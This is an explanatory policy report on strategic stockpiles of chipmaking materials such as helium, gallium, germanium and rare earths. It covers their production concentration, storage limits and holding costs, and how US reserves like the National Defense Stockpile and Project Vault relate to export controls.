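# Strategic stockpiles of chipmaking materials and their role in export control policy

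## Which materials does chipmaking depend on, and who produces them?

A strategic stockpile, or strategic reserve, is a store of material that a government holds for emergencies or directs companies to hold. Chip factories, called fabs, use dozens of gases, metals and chemicals, and one or two countries produce most of the world's supply of several of these. When a war or trade dispute stops that supply, fabs have to rely on existing stocks, which gives governments a reason to stockpile. Ore and gas still in the ground do not count as a stockpile, though geologists also call them "reserves".

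The stock nearest to a fab is normally the inventory that chipmakers and their suppliers hold for commercial reasons. In *Gallium*, a chapter of the US Geological Survey's annual review of minerals, Schnebele (2026) estimated that American users of gallium, a soft metal used in radio and laser chips, held 3,400 kilograms at the end of 2025, or about nine weeks of normal use. China makes 99% of the world's newly produced gallium and can refuse to sell it. Stockpiles, public or private, can help a country hold out longer, but they don't give it control over production.

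An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of a product abroad or requires permission for it. Permission to ship the product to a named buyer is called an export licence. Controls apply mostly to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Chip materials fit this description well. Gallium nitride, for example, is used in both phone chargers and military radar. China now requires licences for exports of gallium, germanium, antimony, tungsten, indium and rare earths, according to the USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026).

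The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips and the tools used to make them. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published rules requiring licences for sales to China of AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, above a set level of performance. The rules also covered tools bound for Chinese fabs that make advanced logic chips (16 or 14 nanometres and below), dense working memory, or flash storage with 128 layers or more. They barred American citizens and residents from helping such fabs without a licence. They also apply to many chips that foreign fabs make with American technology, which matters because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the AI chips that Nvidia designs. In October 2023 the Bureau rewrote the performance thresholds after Nvidia had designed cut-down chips that fell below the original ones.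 In December 2024 it extended the controls to more tools and to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip package. Japan and the Netherlands, home to the other main toolmakers, introduced their own controls in 2023.

Whether a mineral gives its producer leverage over AI hardware depends on how fabs use it and how much losing it would disrupt production.

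### From wafer to package

Smelters turn quartz into silicon metal, and chemical plants purify it. Wafer makers then melt the purified silicon in a crucible, pull a single crystal out of the melt and slice it into thin discs called wafers. Fabs build many chips at once on each wafer. The crucible must be made of quartz pure enough not to contaminate the melt. Two companies near Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply quartz that is more than 99.999% pure. The USGS reports that the first tests on deposits China announced in April 2025 showed a purity of 99.995% to 99.998%, and it knows of no economic substitute for high-purity quartz in most uses. Wafer makers also add traces of other elements to make the silicon conduct, including antimony, which they use chiefly in wafers for power chips. Arsenic and phosphorus do much the same job, so an antimony shortage would do more harm in other uses.

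The next step is deposition, in which the fab passes gases over the wafer to lay down films, some of them a few atoms thick. Tungsten, supplied as tungsten hexafluoride gas, is used for the narrow vertical contacts that join the transistors to the wiring above them, because it fills deep holes well and withstands heat. Chipmakers have started to use molybdenum instead in some layers, but each change requires new equipment and lengthy testing. Tiny quantities of germanium, supplied as germane gas, form a silicon-germanium layer inside some transistors, which strains the silicon and speeds up the current. Helium carries some of these gases into the chamber and helps flush the chamber afterwards.

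In lithography, the fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film, and a scanner projects the circuit pattern onto it in ultraviolet light. Photoresist is a manufactured chemical, and a handful of Japanese firms make most of the world's supply. A fab tunes its whole process to one formula, so it cannot easily switch to another. The lasers in deep-ultraviolet scanners run on a gas mixture that is mostly neon, with a little argon or krypton and fluorine. Laser makers have cut neon use by recycling the gas rather than replacing it. The newest scanners use extreme ultraviolet light from a different source, but fabs that own them still need neon because they print many layers with the older machines. Both kinds of scanner also use strong magnets to move the wafer precisely, and the strongest magnets contain rare earths, a family of seventeen metals with similar chemistry.

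The next step, etching, cuts the pattern into the film and is where helium matters most. A fab may etch a wafer hundreds of times. Mike Corbett of the consultancy Linx told Scientific American in 2026 (*The AI boom is dangerously dependent on helium*) that the shape of the cut depends on the temperature, so every wafer has to be equally warm. Fabs keep the temperature steady by blowing helium against the back of the wafer, because helium carries heat away faster than the other inert gases. Argon and nitrogen cost less, but helium lets fabs process more wafers an hour, and Corbett argues that they would already have switched if they could. Changing helium suppliers is also difficult, since a fab can take months to approve a new one.

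The gases used to etch chips are mostly fluorine compounds. Fluorine reacts with solid silicon to form a gas that pumps can remove. It also corrodes the chamber walls, so toolmakers coat them with an oxide of yttrium, a rare earth. Between steps, fabs often clean the wafer with hydrofluoric acid, one of very few chemicals that dissolve silicon oxide and leave the silicon beneath it nearly untouched. Nearly all of this fluorine comes from fluorspar, a common mineral. The slurry used to polish the wafer flat may contain an oxide of cerium, another rare earth.

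Packaging is the last step, in which the maker cuts up the wafer, mounts the chips and seals them. An AI chip package joins the processor to its stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Some packages use indium solder, and antimony oxide serves as a flame retardant in moulding plastics and circuit boards. According to the USGS, flame retardants and similar products account for 49% of US antimony use, while chips use too little to be listed separately. Many packagers have switched to antimony-free plastics.

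### What the AI chip needs and what surrounds it

Practically every advanced silicon chip is made using helium, fluorine chemicals, photoresist, neon and tungsten, and a fab that ran out of any of them would stop or slow down. Helium is the main concern because nothing else in the process cools as well and because it is hard to store, which limits how well a fab can protect itself against a shortage. According to Scientific American, chipmakers have overtaken the makers and operators of MRI scanners in recent years to become the world's largest users of helium. In the United States, which has fewer fabs than East Asia, fabs, fibre makers and other users of controlled atmospheres together account for only 17% of helium use.

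Gallium is used in compound semiconductors, which are chip materials made of two or more elements, such as gallium arsenide, gallium nitride and indium phosphide. AI processors and the memory beside them are silicon chips, and neither needs much gallium. In an AI data centre, compound semiconductors are used in the equipment around the processor. Lasers made of gallium arsenide or indium phosphide send data between servers as light, and detectors made of related materials turn the light back into current. Gallium nitride transistors convert electricity in some of the power supplies. Germanium has a small role in silicon transistors and is also used in the glass core of optical fibre. The USGS ranks fibre optics first among germanium's uses in the United States.

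A complete stop in gallium supply would not, by itself, halt production of Nvidia's processors, but it would disrupt the supply of optical links that let thousands of processors work as one machine. Silicon transistors could take over the power conversion with some loss of efficiency. Lasers are harder to replace because silicon barely emits light. Schnebele notes that indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in lasers at some wavelengths, but China also dominates indium production. The military would lose more than the AI industry, since many defence systems, notably radar, use gallium chips for which, in Schnebele's judgement, no effective substitute exists.

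### Who produces what

The shares below are calculated from USGS estimates of world output in 2025. The second column matters as much as the last because a country can lead in mining but lag in refining, or the reverse.

| Material | What the figure counts | World output, 2025 | Leading producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | Gas extracted and purified | 190 million cubic metres | United States 43%, Qatar 33%, Russia 9%, Algeria 6% |
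| Neon | Gas distilled from air | 800 million litres | United States 14%; no breakdown for the rest |
| Gallium | Newly produced low-purity metal | About 900 tonnes | China 99%, Russia under 1%, Japan under 1% |
| Germanium | Refined metal | No reliable total | China leads; no shares |
| Antimony | US imports of metal and oxide, 2021–24 | Not applicable | China 55%, Belgium 12%, Thailand 8% |
| Tungsten | Mined metal | 85,000 tonnes | China 79%, Vietnam 4%, Kazakhstan 3% |
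| Rare earths | Mined, as oxide | 390,000 tonnes | China 69%, United States 13%, Australia 7% |
| Fluorspar | Mined mineral | 10 million tonnes | China 60%, Mexico 15%, Mongolia 15% |
| Indium | Refined metal | 1,100 tonnes | China 69%, South Korea 16%, Japan 6% |

Helium is an exception because China produces under 2% of it. The largest producer is the United States, a net exporter, whose production total includes some gas extracted in Canada. But another country's fabs use the most helium. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan rely on Qatar for helium, according to Scientific American. Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced chips.

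The table's data on germanium and antimony are limited. Few germanium producers publish their output, and the USGS warns that the available estimates are hard to verify. The antimony row shows where American buyers got their metal, not necessarily who mined it. Belgium, for example, refines antimony and resells it. The neon row doesn't show that, before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukrainian companies purified a large part of the neon that chipmakers bought, much of which came from Russian steelworks. Supply from both countries is still limited, and most of the new plants are in Asia.

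### By-products and price

High prices normally call forth more supply. For several of these materials they do so weakly, because nobody sets out to produce them.

Gallium occurs in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, at about 50 parts per million. Refineries dissolve the bauxite to extract alumina, the oxide from which smelters make aluminium, and some of the gallium dissolves too. Only refineries with an extra recovery circuit can collect that gallium, and the rest discard it. At the average price of American imports in 2025, $580 a kilogram, the world's gallium output was worth roughly $520 million, while alumina sells for tens of billions of dollars a year. No refinery will process more bauxite just to get more gallium, so in the short run output cannot rise beyond what existing circuits can recover.

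Germanium comes mostly from zinc ores and some coal. A zinc mine in Tennessee supplied a smelter at Clarksville that recovered germanium as a byproduct, until the mine suspended work in November 2023. It stayed shut through 2025, even though the average price of germanium metal in Europe rose from $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025, according to the U.S. Geological Survey.

Helium collects in some natural gas fields, and Qatar separates it while making liquefied natural gas (LNG). Two of its three helium plants use waste gas from the LNG plants, the consultant Phil Kornbluth told Scientific American. If tankers cannot leave port, the LNG tanks fill and the LNG plants stop, which also stops helium production, however high the price of helium. Supply can respond more over several years. Six new helium operations opened in the United States in 2025, and prospectors around the world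 are now drilling for helium in places with no oil or gas. Tungsten and fluorspar have mines of their own, so their producers can respond directly to higher prices, though opening a mine also takes years.

On the buyers' side, price hardly matters either. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, puts this in one line of standard economics. Let *C* be the cost of making one unit of a product, *p* the price of an input and *θ* the share of *C* that the input accounts for. Then

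∂ ln *C* / ∂ ln *p* = *θ*

so for small changes a 10% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by 10% times *θ*. Corbett puts helium at under 1% of the cost of a processed wafer. Double its price and the wafer costs less than 1% more, which no chipmaker would stop production over. Take the helium away and there is no wafer. That is why physical stock matters for these materials in a way that it does not for, say, electricity, where users feel the price long before the supply fails.

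### Concentration in the ground, at the mine and at the refinery

Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. Take each producer's share of the market as a fraction, square it, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ *s*²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a market with one producer scores 10,000, and one with four equal producers scores 2,500. US antitrust agencies classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. For minerals, Akimitsu treats each country as a single producer and gives gallium a score of 9,804, up from 9,401 in 2020 as the last producers outside China dwindled. The same calculation with USGS figures gives about 3,050 for helium and about 3,900 for fluorspar.

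For rare earths, the concentration index rises from 3,394 for ore in the ground to 5,054 for mining and 8,100 for processing, where China's share reaches 90%. The index also rises at each stage for graphite, cobalt and copper. Brazil holds about a quarter of the world's graphite but mines little of it, while China has almost no cobalt ore but refines 79% of the world's cobalt. Akimitsu concludes from this that countries created the concentration rather than inheriting it, so industrial policy could undo it.

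The pattern is probably right, but there is less evidence for chip materials than the claim suggests. Of the four minerals with an index at all three stages, only rare earths appear in the table above. Tungsten rises from 3,064 in the ground to 6,242 at the mine but has no figure for refining, and gallium has no ore of its own to measure. The rare-earth figure for the ground is also out of date, because the USGS cut its estimate for Brazil from 21 million tonnes to 11 million in May, according to its *Revision History for U.S. Geological Survey Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026). With the lower estimate, the index is about 3,800 and China's share of the ore rises from 52% to 59%. The order of the stages stays the same, but the gap between ground and mine narrows by about a quarter.

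Helium seems to follow the pattern too. Estimates of underground helium in the United States, Qatar, Algeria, Russia, Canada and China give an index of roughly 1,850, well below the 3,050 for production, although the American and foreign estimates do not measure quite the same thing. The remedy is different for helium, because ore can be shipped to a new refinery in a friendlier country, just as Congo's cobalt is now shipped to China, but Qatar's helium has to be extracted where its natural gas is produced.

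Gallium best supports Akimitsu's conclusion. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. According to an assessment that Akimitsu cites, existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium output. Schnebele estimates that Germany, Hungary, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Ukraine still have idle plants able to make a combined 100 tonnes a year, five times what the United States consumes. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan gave up production between 2013 and 2016, when cheaper Chinese gallium arrived. China's plants can make 1,600 tonnes a year but made only about 900 in 2025, so Chinese producers could flood the market again at short notice, and anyone considering restarting a German plant has to allow for that.

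## What can be stored, for how long and at what cost?

Cover is the time a stock lasts after supply fails and its holder starts drawing it down. In months, it is

T = S / (D − Q)

where S is the usable stock, D is monthly demand and Q is the monthly supply that still arrives. D − Q is the gap that the stock has to fill. If other suppliers fill the gap, the stock never runs out.

Suppose a country uses 100 units of helium a month, imports all of it and holds 150 units in stock. If a supplier that provides 65% of its imports stops shipping, 35 units still arrive each month, so the stock has to supply only 65 and lasts T = 150 / (100 − 35) = 2.3 months. With no deliveries, it would last 1.5 months. The country can lengthen T by rationing helium or buying it elsewhere. South Korea depended on a single supplier to roughly this degree in 2025, when it bought 64.7% of its imported helium from Qatar,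 according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*.

| Response | Demand, D | Supply, Q | Cover, T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 2.3 months |
| Ration use by 10% | 90 | 35 | 2.7 months |
| Buy 30 units a month elsewhere | 100 | 65 | 4.3 months |
| Both | 90 | 65 | 6.0 months |

The narrower the gap, the more each unit of reduction extends the life of the stock. If the country could cut use by another 10 units and buy another 10, the gap would shrink to 5 units and the same stock would last 30 months.

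Replacement cargoes take time to arrive, though. If the extra 30 units a month start arriving only after two months, the country has already used 130 of its 150 units, and the remaining 20 last about 17 more days. T is then 2.6 months instead of 4.3. Rationing by 10% from the first day would extend T to 3.6 months, but a country that starts rationing only when stocks are low loses most of this gain.

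Official targets rarely measure T directly. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which coordinates its members' emergency oil stocks, reports that national rules require oil stocks equal to between 16 and 90 days of net imports. *Collective security in a fragmented world*, a London School of Economics report (Miller and Morandi, 2026), puts Japan's standard target for critical minerals at 60 days of domestic consumption. For a country that produces half of what it uses, 90 days of net imports is 45 days of consumption. T is longer than either kind of target suggests if some foreign suppliers keep delivering, and shorter if part of the stock is unusable, which is a serious problem for helium.

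### Helium in tanks, cylinders and salt

Gas companies ship most helium as a liquid, because one litre of liquid holds as much helium as more than 700 litres of gas at room temperature. They cool it to −269°C and load it into insulated containers with a jacket of liquid nitrogen, which absorbs heat from outside. When the nitrogen runs out, the helium warms and expands into gas, and the operator has to vent it before the pressure becomes dangerous, a loss called boil-off.

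A container holds liquid helium for about 45 days before the helium escapes. *The AI economy runs on helium* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the liquid as starting to degrade after that, though helium does not spoil. Richard Brook, a former Air Liquide executive, said chipmakers can store at most about a month and a half of supply (*A helium shortage threatens the chip industry*, Oman Observer, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times).

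Boil-off therefore limits how much liquid is worth buying. A fab that uses its oldest container first can hold no more than it will use up before that container warms. If *h* is the storage life in months, then S can't exceed *h* × D, and

T ≤ *h* × D / (D − Q)

With *h* at 1.5 months and a 65% loss of imports, the limit is 2.3 months, the same as in the first row of the table. The fab can outlast the 45 days because fresh deliveries keep replacing part of what it uses. In practice the limit is lower, because the 45 days start when the plant liquefies the gas and the voyage from Qatar to Asia takes several weeks. A government could not raise the limit by spending more on a stockpile of liquid helium, because the surplus would boil off.

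Helium gas keeps indefinitely in steel cylinders, but little storage capacity of this kind exists, the consultant Phil Kornbluth says in DW's *Iran war triggers helium shortage, hits semiconductor supply* (2026). Even at 200 times atmospheric pressure, a litre of gas contains only about a quarter as much helium as a litre of liquid, and the cylinders are heavy. Most liquefaction plants have tanks for only a few days to a week of their own output.

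Only underground storage can hold large amounts of helium for years. Engineers pump water into a thick bed of salt to dissolve a cavern, then fill it with helium. Salt is one of the few rocks that helium barely leaks through. In *World premiere*, Air Liquide announced the first such store for pure helium, 1,300 metres underground at Gronau-Epe in Germany. The company uses brine to adjust the storage volume, which keeps the gas under pressure as the amount in the cavern changes.

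Air Liquide operates the German cavern, owns the right to use it and says it can hold more than a year of the company's helium supply. The other two salt caverns are in Beaumont, Texas. The storage developer Caliche built the older one and later sold it. According to the trade publication GAWDA Media, the American gas company Air Products has exclusive rights to that cavern under a long-term contract. Caliche runs the newer one, which opened in July 2025, and stores helium there for Linde, another gas company. Caliche calls this cavern the largest in the world (Caliche Development Partners 2025). The cavern's capacity is more than three billion cubic feet (about 85 million cubic metres), which Lichtenberg equates to nearly half of world demand in 2025.

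Linde (2025) counts three helium salt caverns in the world, while DW counts four private underground stores, three of them in Texas. The additional store in DW's count is probably the former federal helium reserve near Amarillo, which the US government sold to the gas company Messer in 2024. It holds helium in a natural layer of porous rock rather than a salt cavern.

Gas companies use all of these stores commercially, so the helium in them is company inventory, not a strategic stockpile. Linde has published its cavern's capacity but not how much helium is in it. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have no known salt beds suitable for such caverns. To reach their fabs, helium stored in Texas or Germany has to be liquefied and shipped across an ocean in one of a limited number of containers. For a Korean fab, a cavern in Texas therefore adds nothing to S on the day the supply stops, and it adds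 to Q only after some weeks, at a rate limited by the liquefier and the containers.

### Solids, chemicals and the right grade

Most of the metals are much easier to keep. Ingots of germanium, indium or tungsten can sit in a warehouse for decades. Gallium melts at about 30°C, so it needs a cool room in summer. Melting does the metal no harm, but liquid gallium corrodes aluminium, and it can crack a rigid container because it expands as it freezes. Neon is an inert gas like helium, but fabs need far less of it and can keep it in cylinders.

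Some manufactured chemicals are harder to store. Photoresist contains light-sensitive compounds that react slowly even in the dark, so suppliers usually guarantee it for a few months to a year. A government that bought two years' supply would have to throw much of it away. Lithium hydroxide, a battery chemical, absorbs moisture and degrades in air, and the IEA puts its shelf life at around six months. Humidity control or airtight packaging can slow the degradation, but the only full remedy is to rotate the stock, selling or using old material and replacing it with new.

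Stored material that has not degraded can still be too impure for a fab to use. Primary gallium refineries produce metal that is about 99.99% pure, while makers of compound semiconductors want 99.9999% or better. Reaching that purity takes another refining step, and IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) found that only one or two companies supply the specialised equipment for it. A new refiner also has to pass its customers' certification tests, which is slow. A country that stockpiles low-purity gallium but cannot refine it further has to send the metal abroad before chipmakers can use it, possibly to the country that cut off supply.

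The IEA therefore recommends storing the form in which a country imports a material, provided domestic factories can use it without further processing abroad. A country that grows its own gallium arsenide crystals should keep high-purity gallium, and one that buys finished wafers should keep wafers. The drawback of storing wafers is that one of the wrong diameter or composition may fit no machine in the country, while gallium metal can go into any gallium product. Miller and Morandi add that trade restrictions since 2021 have grown fastest for processed and semi-manufactured products, so a stock of those may protect a country better than a stock of raw ore.

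### Choosing what to stockpile

In January 2026 the IEA described a framework for making these choices, which it has applied to more than 30 forms of mineral. It scores each material on four dimensions:

- **Supply risk** covers how few countries mine and refine the material, how volatile its price is and whether anyone restricts its export.
- **Alternative supply routes** covers the number of suppliers, how easily users can substitute something else, and whether the material is a by-product of another metal.
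- **Strategic importance** depends on military and other strategic uses, along with how much the country imports.
- **Feasibility** depends on warehousing needs, shelf life and how much the product varies from one customer to the next.

Gallium is close to ideal for stockpiling because China refines nearly all of it, it is a by-product, radar makers have no good substitute, and the metal keeps well. Germanium is similar, and the IEA regards it as hard to replace in high-performance optical fibre. Helium, which is not on the IEA's published list of forms, would be hard to stockpile unless the country had a cavern. Photoresist would be unsuitable because it has a short shelf life and varies between customers.

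The scores don't determine how much weight each dimension deserves. The IEA sensibly leaves each country to judge strategic importance largely for itself, so two governments can use the same framework and buy quite different materials. A country with chip fabs and no defence industry would have less reason to stock gallium than the United States does.

### What it costs to hold a stock

The IEA separates the cost of buying the material from the cost of holding it. It treats the purchase as an investment, because the holder gets the money back when it sells or releases the stock. It counts as the true cost whatever the holder spends in the meantime: interest on the money tied up, warehousing, transport, administration, material lost in storage, and the discount it must accept when it sells old stock. The largest of these are usually interest, warehousing and the discount. For those three,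 the yearly cost is roughly

C = *r*V + *w*M + *d*V / L

where V is the value of the stock, *r* the interest rate, *w* the cost of warehousing a tonne for a year, M the number of tonnes, *d* the fraction of its value that old stock loses on sale, and L the number of years between sales.

A tonne of gallium is worth $580,000 at the 2025 import price, so financing it at 5% interest would cost $29,000 a year. Interest is nearly the whole cost of holding gallium, because a tonne takes up only about 170 litres and rarely needs replacing. Cheap, bulky materials such as synthetic graphite cost more to warehouse relative to their value. Lithium hydroxide has a storage life of half a year, so a stockpile would have to be sold and replaced twice a year. If each sale lost 5% of the value, a government would lose 10% of the stock's value a year on top of the interest.

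The IEA estimates that if all its member countries held six months of their imports from the top supplier, operating costs would be about $800,000 for gallium, almost $90 million for rare earth magnets and just under $300 million for lithium hydroxide. The main reason for the difference is volume. World gallium output is only about 900 tonnes a year, while China alone exported some 58,000 tonnes of rare earth magnets in 2024. Magnets also need protection from corrosion, and strict storage requirements can triple warehousing costs per tonne, but the IEA finds that interest is still the largest cost for magnets.

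The six months of cover in these estimates is close to T, because the IEA counts only imports from the top supplier, which equal the gap D − Q when that supplier stops and all others keep shipping. The stock would run out sooner if a second supplier also stopped, or if buyers in other countries outbid IEA members for the remaining supply.

In July 2026 the IEA estimated that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would have a net cost of under $900 million a year for all countries outside the dominant supplier. It also estimated that full Chinese controls on rare earths would put $6.5 trillion a year of production elsewhere at risk. Stockpiling is probably a bargain, but comparing these figures exaggerates its benefit. The $6.5 trillion is the value of all the production that depends on rare earths, and the actual loss would be smaller because some factories would find other material or use less.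 A stock would also prevent only part of that loss, and only while it lasted.

### Who should own it and who should store it

The IEA describes four ways of running a strategic stockpile. They differ in who stores the material and who pays for it.

| Model | Who stores it | Who owns it | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct management | A government department | The government | High-value, standard materials such as gallium and germanium |
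| Public agency | An agency acting for the government | The agency, with state guarantees and subsidies | The same materials |
| Government-owned, industry-held | Companies under contract | The government | Materials that are costly to finance and that companies can rotate |
| Industry-owned | Companies, at a level the government sets | The companies | Magnets, graphite anode material, lithium hydroxide |

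These preferences follow from the costs. Interest is the main cost of storing gallium, and government ownership suits it because governments can usually borrow more cheaply than companies. Financing a tonne costs about $23,000 a year at 4% interest and $46,000 at 8%. Magnets suit company storage because each customer orders particular shapes and grades, and companies already know which ones will be needed, while a ministry would have to guess. Companies can also use old stock in their own production instead of selling it at a discount. Photoresist would suit industry storage for the same reasons, and so would helium, since the gas companies already run the caverns and containers.

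If the government owns the stock and industry stores it, financing is cheap and the material is easy to rotate. But companies may run down their own inventory because they expect to use the government's. The IEA defines industry-held stockpiles as additional to commercial inventory, but a government has to check this, and firms rarely publish what they hold. If a chipmaker holds six weeks of material both before and after a mandate, the government has gained the right to direct that stock, but the supply would last no longer.

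Another advantage of government-run stockpiles, and one that matters for export controls, is that a ministry can choose to buy from a new mine or refinery outside the dominant country, guaranteeing the project a customer. Governments have less influence over where companies buy under a mandate, and many companies would choose the cheapest supplier, which is often the one the stockpile is supposed to guard against. Most existing mineral stockpiles, including those of Japan, South Korea and the United States, use public agencies, while China combines government and industry storage.

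### What the cost model leaves out

The IEA's figures for gallium and magnets use 2024 data, and prices have since changed a lot. By its July 2026 update, gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. Higher interest costs are the smaller problem, because even a fivefold rise in price would increase the gallium bill from $800,000 to only about $4 million. The larger problem is the assumption that the holder will recover most of its money. A government that bought gallium at the European price could lose up to four-fifths of what it paid if China then lifted its controls, which is equal to 16 years of interest at 5%.

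Holding costs also exclude the effect of stockpile purchases on market prices. Miller and Morandi estimated what would happen if seven economies, including China, the European Union and the United States, each built up 180 days of net imports. Together they would need up to 34% of a year's world supply of cobalt and more than 10% for lithium, graphite and copper. Miller and Morandi estimate the price increase by dividing the extra demand by the short-run supply elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. For these metals the elasticity is about 0.32 to 0.35, so an extra 10% of demand would raise prices by 29% to 31%. They call the estimate indicative, and it ignores existing inventories, which would soften the effect. They recommend that governments agree to stagger their purchases.

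Of those four minerals, copper matters most to chipmaking because advanced chips use it for wiring, but fabs use very little of the world's supply. Miller and Morandi left gallium and germanium out of the calculation. Refiners outside China can't raise gallium output quickly, so simultaneous buying would probably raise its price there more than it would raise copper's.

Stocks can also become obsolete. If fabs replaced tungsten with molybdenum in more layers, a government might own years' worth of tungsten gas that few customers need. Miller and Morandi recommend reviewing the list regularly and setting a separate target for each mineral.

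Even a large stockpile would be too small for a very long interruption. The IEA estimates that if the largest supplier of rare earths disappeared from the market in 2035, the rest of the world would lack 60% to 65% of what it needs. Covering a 60% gap for three years would take a stock equal to almost two years of total demand, far above any target described here. New mines and refineries often take longer than three years to build.

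Buying the stock may be the hardest part. The IEA acknowledges that the export restrictions that make a material worth stockpiling also make it difficult to buy. A government that issues export licences can ask what the buyer wants the material for and refuse to supply a reserve intended to weaken its leverage. The IEA advises governments to stock materials that face major risks but are not yet restricted. That advice came too late for gallium and germanium, whose export China has controlled since 2023. Governments that want them now can apply for a Chinese licence, pay the higher price outside China, or help finance new refineries and wait for them to produce the metal.

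## Which governments hold reserves, and how are they run?

The United States, Japan, South Korea and China all keep state stocks of metals that chipmakers use. The European Union is planning a joint stockpile. Taiwan has no known state reserve of chip materials. No government designed its reserve mainly for the chip industry, and the oldest American reserve is meant for wartime use.

### The National Defense Stockpile

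Congress set up the National Defense Stockpile in 1939, and the Strategic and Critical Materials Stock Piling Act still governs it. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), part of the Pentagon, buys and stores the material. The law firm Holland & Hart, writing on Mondaq after Project Vault's launch in February 2026, said the stockpile held 37 materials worth roughly $1.15 billion.

The Pentagon sizes its stockpile by modelling a national emergency, usually a year of war followed by three years of recovery, rather than by setting a target in days of supply. For each material, its planners estimate how much the armed forces and essential industries would need and how much would still arrive. The stockpile ought to cover the difference, added up over the four years.

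The Act restricts the stockpile to national defence and bars its use for economic or budgetary purposes. The president can order a release whenever he judges that national defence requires it, and officials he designates can do so during a declared war or national emergency. The Breakthrough Institute's *Taking Inventory of Critical Mineral Stockpiling* concludes that the stockpile cannot serve private industry outside an armed conflict. The Act is slightly less restrictive, but a fab that ran short of germanium in a trade dispute could not count on getting any from the stockpile.

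The Breakthrough Institute counted 14,000 kilograms of germanium that the US government could release, about half a year of American consumption. The USGS listed no government stock of gallium at the start of 2025.

The DLA has far more money than it did for most of the past three decades, when it mainly sold off Cold War stocks. Congress gave the stockpile $2 billion in its 2025 budget law, and the agency committed $2 billion to purchases in fiscal year 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DLA Puts $2B Toward National Defense Stockpile Materials*. That commitment is more than the whole stockpile was worth in February, though delivery can take years. Eric Mata, who runs the stockpile, said most of the critical mineral awards were meant to signal demand to American producers. Purchases range from vanadium pentoxide to high-purity aluminium. In September 2025 the agency also signed a five-year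 contract for up to $245 million of antimony. In May 2025 its staff and a contractor assessed whether germanium from surplus military optics at an air base in Georgia could be made into new ingots.

### How Project Vault works

Project Vault is a reserve for civilian manufacturers. President Trump announced it on 2 February 2026, the day the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), the US export credit agency, approved a loan of up to $10 billion for it. EXIM (2026) says the reserve, formally named the US Strategic Critical Minerals Reserve, will store raw materials at sites across the country.

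A private company, VaultCo, manages the US mineral reserve, and the Export-Import Bank (EXIM) has only a non-voting observer on the board, a bank spokesman told Northey (*Trump's mineral stockpile takes shape*, 2026). Brett Lambert, a specialist in defence supply chains, became executive chairman in July, according to EXIM's *Brett Lambert Announced as Executive Chairman of Vault* (2026). Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen objected that EXIM ought to have a vote and that trading firms could use the scheme to collude. Heidi Crebo-Rediker of the Council on Foreign Relations answered that EXIM's loan contract lets it see how the reserve operates, and that Congress can oversee the reserve through EXIM.

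Vault has no statute of its own. Its legal basis is a loan that the US Export-Import Bank (EXIM) made under a charter due to expire on 31 December 2026 unless Congress renewed it. When the charter lapsed in 2015, EXIM stopped making new loans but kept servicing existing ones, so a second lapse would probably harm Vault's growth more than it would affect money already lent.

Private investors supply the rest of the capital, up to $1.67 billion in preferred equity according to the Atlantic Council. Holders of preferred equity are paid after lenders but before ordinary shareholders. Holland & Hart attributed this money to manufacturers such as General Motors, Google and Boeing. Global Trade Review's *Critical mineral stockpile project wins ‘largest ever’ US Exim loan*, citing Bloomberg, attributed it to institutional investors, which is more likely because manufacturers already pay through fees.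 The $12 billion usually given for the whole scheme is the loan plus this equity, rounded up.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), a manufacturer tells VaultCo which mineral it needs, in what grade and quantity, and makes a long-term financial commitment. VaultCo then buys and stores the material. The manufacturer pays a commitment fee, storage costs and interest on the loan in return for guaranteed access when one of several pre-defined market disruptions occurs. In normal times, it may withdraw part of the material each year if it replaces what it takes. EXIM's chairman, John Jovanovic, said manufacturers would replace the material at the price at which they withdrew it (Fortnam, 2026, *Project Vault Sends Positive Signals To Stakeholders, But They Want More Details*).

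Suppose a laser maker commits to one tonne of gallium. The price outside China was about $2,100 a kilogram in late summer 2026, according to Asia Times, so VaultCo borrows $2.1 million and buys the metal. If the interest rate were 5%, the laser maker would owe $105,000 a year, plus storage and the fee. In a quiet year it might withdraw 200 kilograms for $420,000. VaultCo refunds the $420,000 when the laser maker returns 200 kilograms, so the laser maker's net cost for the withdrawn metal is what it paid for the replacement.

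Inside China, gallium cost about $247 a kilogram. If Beijing lifted its export controls and the world price fell to that level, the tonne would be worth about $247,000, but the laser maker would still be committed to buying it at the fixed price of $2.1 million. These repurchase commitments make manufacturers bear the risk of a price fall, which a government would bear on its own stockpile. They protect the taxpayer only as long as the manufacturers stay solvent and the contracts require them to pay that price, and VaultCo has not published the contracts.

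Vault is somewhere between a strategic stockpile and company inventory. The state lends most of the money and the purpose is emergency supply, but the companies decide what goes in.

### Who may draw on Vault, and when

Only companies that have made commitments can draw on VaultCo's stockpile. When VaultCo releases material, it sells it back to those companies rather than on the open market, according to the Atlantic Council. Accounts differ on how much each company can take. Mayer Brown refers to guaranteed access to specified materials, while Holland & Hart wrote that participants would have access to the entire stockpile in a major disruption. If participants can draw on the entire stockpile, one company could take germanium that another had paid to store.

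Three months after the launch, VaultCo still had not published its release triggers or sourcing rules, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Project Vault*. The wording of the triggers matters for chip materials because China usually restricts supply by delaying export licences. A total ban would surely count as a disruption, but a licence application left pending in Beijing for five months might not.

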